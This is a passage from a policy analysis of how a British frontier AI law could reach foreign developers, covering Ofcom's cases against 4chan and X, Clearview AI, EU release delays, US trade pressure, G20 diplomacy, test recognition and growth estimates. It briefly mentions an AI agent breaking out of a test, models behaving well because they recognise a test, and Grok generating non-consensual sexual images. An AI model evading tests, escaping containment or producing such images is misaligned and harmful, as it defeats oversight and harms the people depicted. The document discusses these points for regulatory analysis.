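A bill would reach the most companies abroad if it applied to any that offer a model to people in Britain. The Online Safety Act 2023 already covers foreign websites and apps that target British users or have a significant number of them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to drop the service, or internet providers to block it. A frontier AI bill could copy all of this. Blocking a chatbot's website would be fairly easy, though people could get round the block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. It would be much harder to block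 a model that other companies have built into their own software.

A regulator can enforce the law more easily against a company with a British office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind all have staff in London. Officials can demand documents from a local subsidiary and seize its assets if it doesn't pay a fine. But a subsidiary that only sells subscriptions can't retrain or withdraw the model. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom hold companies in the same group jointly liable, and a frontier AI Act would need a similar rule.

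If the computing happens in Britain, an inspector can enter the data centre, and the operator can switch off the servers even if the developer objects. No other link to Britain gives such direct control, but this one is also the easiest to avoid, because developers choose where to train their models. A strict rule that applied only to British servers would mostly lead companies to rent servers elsewhere.

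The government can also use its position as a customer, because it doesn't need jurisdiction over a company to stop buying from it. Ministers could refuse contracts to any developer that rejects testing. They also want more control over what other organisations buy, through the late amendments on risky suppliers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explains that a minister could order firms in sectors such as energy, water and health to stop using a supplier on national security grounds, and to remove products already installed. These powers are modelled on the law Britain used to restrict Huawei equipment in its 5G networks, but ministers wouldn't have to tell the supplier about the order. An order like this binds the British buyer, so it works wherever the supplier is, but the buyer bears the cost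 of finding a replacement.

Britain has made large foreign companies comply with other laws. Airbus, which is based in France, agreed in 2020 to pay Britain €991 million to settle a bribery case, under an Act that covers foreign companies doing part of their business in Britain. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of another American company, Activision Blizzard, and approved it only after the companies changed the deal. Both Airbus and Microsoft had a lot of business in Britain to protect.

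### 4chan and the unpaid fines

The American message board 4chan has no such business. In April 2025 Ofcom asked it for a record of how it had assessed the risk of illegal content, and got no reply. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties* (2025) records that Ofcom fined the site £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests, plus £100 a day, and added £520,000 in March 2026, most of it for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom also ordered 4chan to introduce the checks, assess its risks and rewrite its terms of service by 2 April, or pay up to £800 a day until June.

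4chan refused. It and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign government bodies from being sued (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He wrote that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He didn't decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in America.

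His remarks on that question should still worry anyone drafting a British AI law. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) quotes the judge as saying that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and are "not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments", meaning judgments that punish rather than compensate. Byrne is partisan, and the remarks aren't binding because the judge didn't need them to decide the case. But an AI developer could use the second point against any British fine, even one unrelated to free speech. Parliament would be wise to assume that a regulator can collect fines only from a company's assets in Britain.

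By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total, but only two providers had paid. They paid £135,000, less than 2% of the total. These figures come from *Online Safety Act*, a letter to peers from Ofcom's head of online safety (Griffiths, 2026).

That figure is a poor guide to how frontier developers would behave. Griffiths explains that Ofcom began with small, risky services, nearly all of them overseas, and that some had set themselves up to avoid enforcement. If a company has assets in Britain, as the biggest technology firms usually do, Ofcom can get a judgment from a British court and send in bailiffs. If OpenAI wanted to keep selling to British companies, it would find such a judgment much harder to ignore than 4chan would.

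Some services also change their behaviour without paying. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that a pornography provider had introduced age checks as the regulator fined it £730,000. According to an account of Ofcom's evidence to MPs, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), four of the sites that hadn't paid had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. Preston Byrne says that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. The others may not have complied fully, but open defiance seems to be rare.

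When a pornography site blocks British users, it achieves most of the law's purpose, because British children can no longer easily see the site. An AI developer that blocked British users would solve much less, because someone abroad could still use the model against Britain.

Griffiths's letter also identifies two gaps in Ofcom's powers that a frontier AI bill could avoid. Ofcom can't ask a court to disrupt a company's business just because the company hasn't paid a fine. It also can't seek an order against a site that has blocked British users but could easily let them back in.

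### X and Grok's intimate images

The dispute over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is a closer test of whether British law can bind AI companies abroad. In January 2026 people were reportedly using Grok to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. On 12 January Ofcom began investigating whether X had broken its duties to protect British users from illegal content.

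Nine months later Ofcom had not fined X or issued a provisional finding against it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says officials had by then found a separate fault, which let some users see pornography without proving their age. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom dropped that part of the case for the time being, made no finding on it, and concentrated on illegal content.

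It also disclosed new restrictions on Grok that day, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, cited X as an example of a company that had changed in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). But The News International also cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented. X, unlike 4chan, seems to have been willing to talk to the regulator and change some things, but Ofcom has not yet shown that it can make the company stop.

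Cheshire also told MPs that Ofcom hadn't known what Grok had done until it investigated. A frontier AI regulator would have the same problem, which is a good reason to give it the power to demand information. British courts have backed that power against large companies. In the autumn Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content, and lost because they couldn't show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports that Meta argued in a separate case that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of "unprecedented" size. A frontier AI Act could avoid some of that argument by including a definition of worldwide revenue.

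Ofcom could investigate Grok because people were sharing its images on a social network. The Online Safety Act doesn't cover chatbots that don't connect users with each other, don't search several websites and can't produce pornography, as the law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. The Act has no test for whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

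### Clearview AI and data protection law

Data protection law can reach a foreign company that sells nothing in Britain. Clearview AI, an American company, copied photographs of people from websites and social media into a database that its customers, such as foreign police forces, search by face. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million for including British residents and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal agreed with it that British data protection law didn't apply.

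A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), it held that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, which brought the company within the law wherever it was based. Working for foreign police forces and governments didn't exempt it. The tribunal didn't decide whether the fine should stand and sent that question back to the lower tribunal, according to the law firm RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

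Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 19 October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). The company argued that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

The Upper Tribunal's ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants a law based on harm in Britain rather than sales there, but the case has been slow. The courts have spent more than four years on whether the law applies at all, while AI developers now replace their best models every few months. A frontier AI Act could shorten such disputes by stating exactly which foreign companies it covers. It could also require those companies to obey safety orders while they appeal, provided a judge could quickly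 suspend an order that was plainly wrong.

### Whether companies keep AI products out of Europe

Europe's experience can test Reynolds's fear that Britain would lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

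The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases they found to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, but most of the cases came before its rules on general-purpose models took effect, and all of them came before the Commission could enforce those rules.

Smith uses the 7% figure to argue that regulation is already holding Britain back. But Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a widely used index of capability. The EU did once, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late, though European software developers could build on the model from the same day as Americans.

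Companies have also held back AI products and features. Taylor Wessing (2024) lists three cases from that year in which companies or commentators pointed to EU rules: Apple and the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI and the AI Act, and Meta and data protection law. The firm expected the delays to be short, and they mostly were. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. OpenAI's advanced voice mode arrived about a month late. Google's first chatbot, Bard, had taken nearly four months to reach the EU in 2023, after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information.

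Companies have kept some products out of the EU altogether. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, it refused to license the image-reading versions to people and companies based in the EU, though British users could have them.

Companies sometimes keep products out of a market with strict rules, even one as large as the EU, but they have usually delayed a particular product for weeks or months rather than leaving the market. Britain is a smaller market, so they would lose less by delaying there, and its better record on delays so far may partly reflect gentler enforcement. This is a reason to be careful about what a British law demands, but it doesn't support the idea that any law would leave the country without these companies' products.

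The GovAI researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in Britain or the EU in the first five months of 2026. American export controls on Fable and Mythos then caused a serious interruption in June. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

### A developer's decision, with invented figures

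A developer deciding whether to stay in Britain might compare its British profit with two costs. The first is the cost of complying here. The second is the cost of the precedent, because other countries may copy a rule once companies have accepted it:

stay if UK profit > cost of compliance + expected cost of the precedent

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the developer makes £200 million a year in Britain. It thinks there is a 50% chance that ten other countries will copy any duty it accepts, and that complying in each would cost as much as it does in Britain. The expected cost of the precedent is then five times the cost of complying in Britain.

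| Duty | Cost in Britain | Expected cost of precedent | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and report incidents | £2m | £10m | £12m | Stay |
| Give AISI early access, much as now | £8m | £40m | £48m | Stay |
| Pass a separate set of British tests | £40m | £200m | £240m | Leave |
| Wait three months before every release | £50m | £250m | £300m | Leave |

The developer leaves once a duty costs it more than about £33 million a year in Britain. If it thought no other country would copy the rule, it would stay in all four cases, since even the three-month wait costs far less than the £200 million it would give up by leaving. Its threat to leave therefore comes mostly from the prospect of other countries copying the rule.

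The developer could also keep selling its older models in Britain and hold back only the newest one, rather than leave completely. If that lost it £60 million instead of the £200 million from leaving, it would hold the model back over any duty costing more than £10 million a year. This fits what companies have done in Europe, where they have often delayed products but seldom abandoned the market.

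Reporting duties add little work because a company can send much the same report to several governments. They also set little precedent, since California and the EU already have similar rules. Separate tests add much more work. If ten governments each design their own, the developer has to prepare the model, support the testers and answer their questions ten times, using the same few experts. A delayed release hurts the developer even more when competitors bring out new models every few months, because the model may soon be out of date. British testers could reduce both the work and the delay by accepting good evidence from tests done elsewhere and by starting before the developer is ready to release.

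In early 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted data that customers had stored with it. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest form of encrypted storage from British users. The company had always said that a way in for one government would weaken security for everyone. Complying would also have set a precedent, and other governments would certainly have asked for the same access. A duty to hand over an AI model's parameters might raise similar concerns, but a duty to report incidents would not.

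### Pressure from Washington

Apple also had help from the American government, which pressed Britain to drop the order. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to do so. Soon afterwards, the Home Office reportedly issued a narrower order limited to British users.

Donald Trump has made foreign technology rules a trade issue. In February 2025 he signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations he thought unfair to American technology companies, and naming Britain as one to investigate. That June, Canada scrapped its digital services tax, a levy on the revenue of large online companies, two days after he broke off trade talks over it. Britain kept its own digital services tax when it agreed a trade deal with him in May 2025. In December 2025 the US government paused a technology partnership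 with Britain, according to press reports, because it wanted concessions in wider trade disputes that included the tax.

Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* describes the 4chan case over the Online Safety Act as an added strain on relations between the British and American governments. Two bills now before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in September and let Americans sue foreign regulators over orders they regard as censorship, according to Tsai's extracts. Preston Byrne campaigns for the GRANITE Act. Either bill could expose Ofcom to damages in the United States, although an order to report a cyberattack would be hard to describe as censorship.

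These disputes have mostly been about tax, encryption and speech, so they don't show how Washington would respond to a British law on AI safety. It would probably object to fines that took a large share of American companies' revenue, as it did to the digital services tax. The Tony Blair Institute advised ministers in 2024 to stay as consistent as they could with American and EU rules, and that advice still holds. But following it leaves Britain exposed to policy changes in Washington, because a British duty that matches an American one will look much more provocative if the Americans repeal theirs.

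### Models that anyone can download

Trade pressure and British offices hardly matter if the developer doesn't need British customers. A Chinese company that gives away an open-weight model may have no office, income or contracts in Britain, so the regulator would have nothing from which to collect a fine. Italy's data protection regulator ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the company's models and run them on their own computers.

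Some researchers think these developers will become more careful anyway. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a possible future in which concern for reputation and market access gradually pushes them towards more responsible releases, while Europe uses its trade and regulatory weight to shape the standards. This is plausible for a company that also sells a paid service. But this scenario depends on the size of the EU market, and Britain alone would have much less influence. A single developer that didn't care about European customers could still put a dangerous model into circulation.

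British law still applies to people who use such a model in Britain. Under the supplier powers in the cyber bill, a minister could perhaps order a water company to remove an unsafe Chinese model from its systems. The order would not affect a criminal who had already saved the model to a laptop.

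## Domestic law first or international agreement first

Burnham and his ministers want international principles before a British AI law, because a British order to a Chinese developer cannot delete a dangerous model that a criminal has already saved to a laptop. An agreement with China might have stopped the developer from publishing it. Their critics want Parliament to legislate first, so that Britain has a working law to show other countries. The Tony Blair Institute was less concerned with which came first and advised ministers to stay close to rules that companies already follow elsewhere.

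### What is on the table

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted G20 members to agree common principles and standards, according to *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

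On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. He hopes G20 members will agree to it at their summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It would be based on the four principles he set out that day: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI for good. So far these are only a British proposal. The Prime Minister's Office announced them as a call for agreement and named no government that had accepted them.

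The principle on openness should be the easiest to agree on, because California and the EU already make developers report serious incidents. The principle on AI for good may be the most contentious. In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham said developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". That is hard to reconcile with open-weight release, which many Chinese developers have built their business on.

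In the letter they sent Burnham the day before, AISI's directors described a technical problem with the principle of human control. They wrote that there were "no known methods" to ensure a model always does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems. To show how much AI research AI already does, they cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. If they are right, governments could all promise to keep humans in control without being able to test whether anyone had kept the promise.

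The letter is advice and binds nobody. The other recent proposals are not binding either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention could bind the countries that ratified it, but this one has no text yet. In a speech, the head of MI6 called for testing before release, and Constantin mentions no agreement behind her call.

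On 4 December, technology companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles at a summit hosted by the King. The Ditchley Foundation, which holds private conferences on world affairs, drew them up with people from government and universities, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026). The principles are meant to keep AI centred on people and to protect the environment. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) also lists "existential risks" as a concern. The companies made these promises to the foundation and the King, who have no power to fine them.

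### The case for waiting

The argument for putting international agreement first is that AI's dangers cross borders. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point at a policy session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, and concluded that countries have to act together. Narayan said in October that because developers distribute capable models openly, no country can be "an isolated island". Britain's safety therefore depends mostly on what American and Chinese developers do. If a British law can't change what they do but does annoy them, it has drawbacks and little benefit. Reynolds told the BBC that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

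Companies would also find one set of international rules easier to follow than twenty national ones, and the UK might be less convincing as a neutral mediator if it had just fined an American developer.

The weak point of putting international agreement first is that the agreement may never come. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the United States and China on board. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the Compact. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that the United States, which holds the presidency until Britain takes over, planned to press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* names Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, as the official urging lighter regulation. Brookings'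 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the United States and China have been moving further apart.

Burnham's principles might survive American opposition, since none of them calls for a new international body. Without such a body, someone else would have to do the independent checking, most obviously national institutes such as AISI.

Britain could also start with a smaller group of countries. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing". At the session with Russell, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe argued that middle-sized powers could gain from pooling their resources. A developer might give up British customers to avoid a costly duty, but it would be much more reluctant to give up British, Japanese, Canadian and Brazilian customers at once. The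 coalition would still do little about a Chinese company that gives its models away.

Even a successful summit wouldn't produce a law. G20 declarations have no legal force, and a treaty doesn't change anyone's legal duties in Britain until Parliament passes an Act. Britain signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but ratified it only in 1996, after Parliament had criminalised the weapons and given inspectors the right to enter premises.

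If G20 leaders agreed the Compact in November 2027 and ministers introduced a bill at once, a contested bill might become law in about January 2029, only months before the next general election must take place. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, the rate Narayan gave, models could by then complete tasks 32 times as long as in December 2026. Burnham seems to see the problem, as Business Quarter reports that he admitted governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit.

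### Whether "no one country" means no British law

Ministers are right that no single country can solve the problem, but a national law can still be worth passing if it removes only part of the risk. For example, Britain can't end money laundering by itself, but it still requires its banks to report suspicious payments.

The argument also has to show that a British law would leave Britain worse off than no law. That could happen if companies withheld their models from Britain, or if developers moved dangerous work to a country with weaker rules. Britain might also lose bargaining power by restraining its own developers before other countries had offered anything in return, although it has little such power to lose, since Google DeepMind is its only leading laboratory.

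Whether a domestic law can work without an international agreement depends on the duty it imposes. A report that an AI agent has broken out of a test helps the National Cyber Security Centre warn British hospitals, even if other countries don't require such reports. Protection for whistleblowers in Britain works just as well if other countries have none. Giving AISI a right to examine models sold in Britain is a little riskier, because a company might leave, but the findings would be useful without a treaty.

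If Britain alone limited the use of AI to build better AI, Google DeepMind would have to stop the work or move it, and its American competitors would carry on. The same goes for a ban on releasing the parameters of powerful models. Automated AI research is the danger Burnham stressed most on 30 November, so he has a good reason to want other countries involved. He has no comparable reason to delay a reporting duty until they are.

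Parliament could treat the two kinds of duty differently in one Act. Reporting and access duties could start immediately, while limits on automated research could start once a list of other countries had adopted similar limits. Acts often contain sections that take effect only when ministers decide, but ministers may never bring them into force. The Easter Act 1928 would fix the date of Easter, but the government was to consult the churches before bringing it into force, and nearly a century later the Act is still not in force. An AI Act would need a date by which ministers had to explain to Parliament why the stricter duties had not yet started.

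### The case for going first

Burnham plans to ask other governments to make developers report incidents quickly. Britain doesn't yet require this itself, so a foreign minister could fairly ask why other countries should. Passing a British Act would remove that objection. It would also give negotiators a tested text to work from instead of a principle, including a definition of "incident" that lawyers had already argued over.

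Governments copy each other on AI. Britain founded its institute in 2023 without waiting for other countries, and a year later the institute was one of ten members of an international network. New York rewrote its frontier AI law within months of passing it, adopting California's revenue test. These examples are encouraging, but a British law would be harder to spread. A testing institute doesn't threaten any company's business, and California has influence because so many developers have their headquarters there, whereas Britain would have to rely on the quality of its law.

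The ozone treaties are a more serious precedent. The United States banned most aerosols containing CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1978. A general treaty followed in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on production in 1987. By then American manufacturers had a reason to want their foreign competitors under the same rules. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a similar structure for AI, with a general treaty on shared aims and separate protocols on urgent problems, including public safety. But the United States was a very large producer of CFCs, so its ban made a difference on its own, and scientists could measure the damage. Britain makes few frontier models, and AISI's letter shows that researchers are far from being able to measure control.

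Britain's own digital services tax is a closer match, because it also fell mainly on American technology companies. Ministers introduced it in 2020 and promised to remove it once countries had agreed an international solution. More than 130 countries agreed the outline of one in 2021, but the treaty to implement it had not taken effect by May 2025, when Britain kept the tax in its trade deal with Trump. If Britain had waited for the treaty, it would have gone years without the revenue. But the United States repeatedly threatened tariffs over the tax, and supporters of a domestic AI law should expect the same if their bill costs American companies a lot of money.

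### Rules that Britain could borrow

The Tony Blair Institute wanted Britain to work on common standards through the network of AI institutes. To stay close to existing American and European rules, Britain could copy them into an Act or treat a company that obeys them as having met its British duty. The effect of either approach would depend on what those rules require of developers, and some require very little.

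The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the most. Signing it is voluntary, but a signatory whose model poses systemic risk has to:

- write a safety framework and keep it up to date;
- assess each such model for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
- bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions;
- protect the model's parameters from theft;
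- give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on sale;
- report serious incidents, within two days if they disrupt critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death.

This is close to what the companies promised at Seoul, but adds deadlines and an official to receive the documents. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and doesn't need the Commission's approval before release.

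The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty that places duties on governments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes it as creating a legal duty to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life, with the EU, the United States and Britain among its supporters. Governments must apply the convention to public bodies and to companies acting for them, but each government chooses how to deal with the risks from other companies. They can also leave out national security and most research on systems that are not yet in use. Ratifying the convention would be worthwhile for the people the Joint Committee on Human Rights is worried about, but it would give frontier developers almost no guidance on how to test a model for biological weapons risks.

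In the United States, the states have gone further than Congress. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state. All frontier developers there must publish a report when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January, New York's law will set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours.

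| Regime | What a frontier developer has to do | Does it bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assess and report on each model with systemic risk, use outside evaluators, report incidents | The code binds only signatories who want its benefits; the AI Act behind it binds everyone who sells in the EU |
| Council of Europe convention | Nothing directly | No, it binds governments that ratify it |
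| Network of AI institutes | Nothing; members compare methods and run joint tests | No |
| California and New York | Publish a framework and reports, report incidents | Yes, in New York from January 2027 |
| US federal rules | Report security incidents, according to Trump's AI task force | No general safety statute; Congress is considering a draft bill |

The least burdensome UK rule would require developers to send AISI whatever they send EU or Californian authorities, on the same day, which would add perhaps an hour's work. California's law is a useful model for drafting this rule, since it lets the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own.

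If Britain borrows EU or American rules, it will depend on rules it has no vote on, and part of its regime might lapse if Congress overrode the state laws. An Act could avoid this by setting out the duty in full and treating the foreign document as one way to meet it, so that the British duty would remain even if California repealed its rule.

### Accepting another country's tests

Recognising another government's tests is harder than sharing documents, because Britain would be relying on that government's judgement of whether a model is dangerous.

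Britain and the United States already accept some of each other's inspections of medicine factories, so a plant in New Jersey doesn't need separate inspections by both countries. This works because both inspect against detailed written standards. Frontier AI has no agreed standard for passing a model, so for now Britain could sensibly recognise American evidence (the tests, settings and full results) but not an American verdict that a model is safe.

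Suppose a San Francisco developer finishes a model next spring and wants to launch it in Britain and the US on the same day. The American government's testers spend four weeks on the model. AISI then receives their full results and has one week before the launch.

| American evidence | Accept or repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on automated tests of programming and scientific knowledge | Accept | The same test on the same version should give nearly the same score |
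| Audit of how the company guards the model's parameters | Accept if recent | A second visit to the same building would find little that was new |
| Attempts to get past safeguards on biological weapons | Repeat in part | Different attackers find different weaknesses |
| Hacking tests | Accept the general results, repeat on copies of British systems | Britain won't want to share the weak points of its hospitals and power grid |
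| Tests for deception and sabotage | Repeat if the first results were clean | A model may behave well because it recognises a test |

AISI needs to check an ally's test results much less when they show a dangerous capability than when they show none. If American testers report that the model can help a novice make a pathogen, AISI can accept that finding and spend its week on the safeguards. If they report finding nothing, AISI learns less, because they may have missed something.

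AISI would also have to confirm that the American results applied to the version of the model sold in Britain. A developer may change the safeguards in the last days before a launch, or give the British version different tools.

National security is the main reason to keep some tests at home. British intelligence may know that a group is trying to make a particular toxin, and AISI's testers could ask the model about it without telling a foreign government why. American officials evidently think similarly, since they wanted to be the first to test the September models that Kelly described. An agreement to share results might have given Britain some findings to use while AISI waited. But it might equally have failed at once, since a government that withholds a model can also withhold the test results.

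Britain can accept foreign tests on its own. It needs an agreement only if it wants other countries to accept tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which would save developers time and make AISI's work more valuable to them. But accepting a foreign test means counting it towards a British requirement, and Britain currently has no such requirement.

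## Does regulation help or harm the British economy

Ministers and their critics both say they are defending growth. Jonathan Reynolds fears that the country could lose access to the best models if it passes an AI law, while the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee titled its case for new rules *Guardrails for growth*. Each side makes several claims about cause and effect, some with much better evidence than others.

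### The claims on each side

Supporters of regulation argue most often that rules make people trust AI, and that people who trust it use it more. In a June debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Holmes called for a broad law, linked growth with public trust, and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) gives the example of hospitals, where mistakes in AI-assisted diagnosis could make patients more suspicious and slow the NHS's use of the technology.

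They also say that companies invest more readily once they know the rules. In its 2024 paper on the bill, the Tony Blair Institute argued that well-designed regulation could unlock investment in digital infrastructure, and asked ministers for a clear timetable so that developers would know what to expect. They also claim that British firms could sell AI testing to other countries, and that preventing a serious incident costs less than recovering from one.

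Opponents reply that companies must pay lawyers and testers to comply, and that customers wait longer for new products. Investors may choose a country with fewer rules. Large companies can spread compliance costs over far more sales than a start-up can, so a law meant to restrain them may protect them from competition.

### Where the £400 billion comes from

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It started from an estimate by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They expect AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity (output per hour worked). The committee applied this range to current output of about £2.9 trillion.

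At the top of the range, 1.3% of £2.9 trillion is £38 billion. Compounding that growth for ten years gives the larger figure:

£2.9 trillion × (1.013^10 − 1) = £400 billion

The same sum at the bottom of the range gives much less:

£2.9 trillion × (1.004^10 − 1) = £118 billion

| Extra productivity growth each year | Gain after ten years | Value at today's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (a low forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu) | 1.0% | £29 billion |
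| 0.4 points (bottom of the OECD range) | 4.1% | £118 billion |
| 0.97 points (middle OECD scenario) | 10.1% | £294 billion |
| 1.3 points (top of the OECD range) | 13.8% | £400 billion |

The committee acknowledged the range by writing "up to", but a reader who sees only £400 billion will think the estimate is firmer than it is. The estimate also assumes that people will keep working as many hours as they do now. If AI put many of them out of work, output per hour could rise by 13.8% while total output rose by much less.

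Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, calculated the OECD range by multiplying three numbers: how much AI improves performance on a task, the share of tasks it can help with, and the share of firms that will use it in their main business. They set the performance improvement at 30%, the average of the three most precisely measured effects in experiments. For the share of firms, they assumed that AI would spread as slowly as electricity did, as fast as mobile phones did, or at a pace in between, as computers and the internet did. They had no comparable figure for current British use, so they inferred one from the country's skills, digital infrastructure and mix of industries.

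The top of the range requires adoption as fast as that of mobile phones, plus additional software built on the language models of 2023. Today's models can do far more, so even the top figure could be too low.

The gains probably won't arrive evenly either. *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer from DSIT, the former technology department, converts the same OECD estimates into pounds, assuming that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. In its middle scenario, the share of firms using AI seriously rises from 5% in 2024 to 19% in 2030 and 47% in 2034. AI would be worth £117 billion in 2030 under that scenario, within a range of £55 billion to £140 billion that the department called highly uncertain.

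*The UK’s £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology*, by the consultancy BCG, estimates total gains of £400 billion to £1 trillion over ten years. The committee's £400 billion, by contrast, is the gain in the tenth year alone. Adding up the gains in the committee's top case over all ten years would give more than £2 trillion.

All of these figures are estimates of what AI is worth. The OECD scenarios differ in how fast firms adopt AI and what it can do, and none compares a country that regulates AI with one that doesn't. The committee doesn't estimate how much of the £400 billion depends on regulation. Filippucci and colleagues recommend that governments invest in infrastructure and skills and protect competition. They also say the gains depend on access to the world's most advanced models, which supports Reynolds's concern.

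If the gain rises in proportion to adoption, each percentage point of firms using AI in 2034 is worth roughly £6 billion a year (£294 billion divided by 47). A law that moved adoption one point above or below 47% would therefore raise or lower the annual gain by about that amount.

### Whether rules raise trust, and trust raises use

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) reports an Ipsos survey of 3,727 adults. The most common obstacle to using AI was lack of trust in what it produces, which 38% cited. Among people who used AI every week, 26% thought it a risk to society, compared with 56% of those who never used it. Weekly users were still more positive after the researchers allowed for age and other personal characteristics.

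This association may exist because people use AI when they trust it, or because they come to trust it after using it. The Tony Blair Institute thinks both happen. If the main effect is that use builds trust, free training would increase adoption more than a law would.

People also use AI that they don't fully trust. In an official survey of 30,698 adults, DSIT (2026) found that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months, although 74% worried that it might give them inaccurate information.

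Businesses give mostly practical reasons for not using AI. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 3,500 firms in early 2025, which could give more than one reason:

| What prevented firms from adopting AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| No use for it identified | 71% |
| Lack of skills or expertise | 60% |
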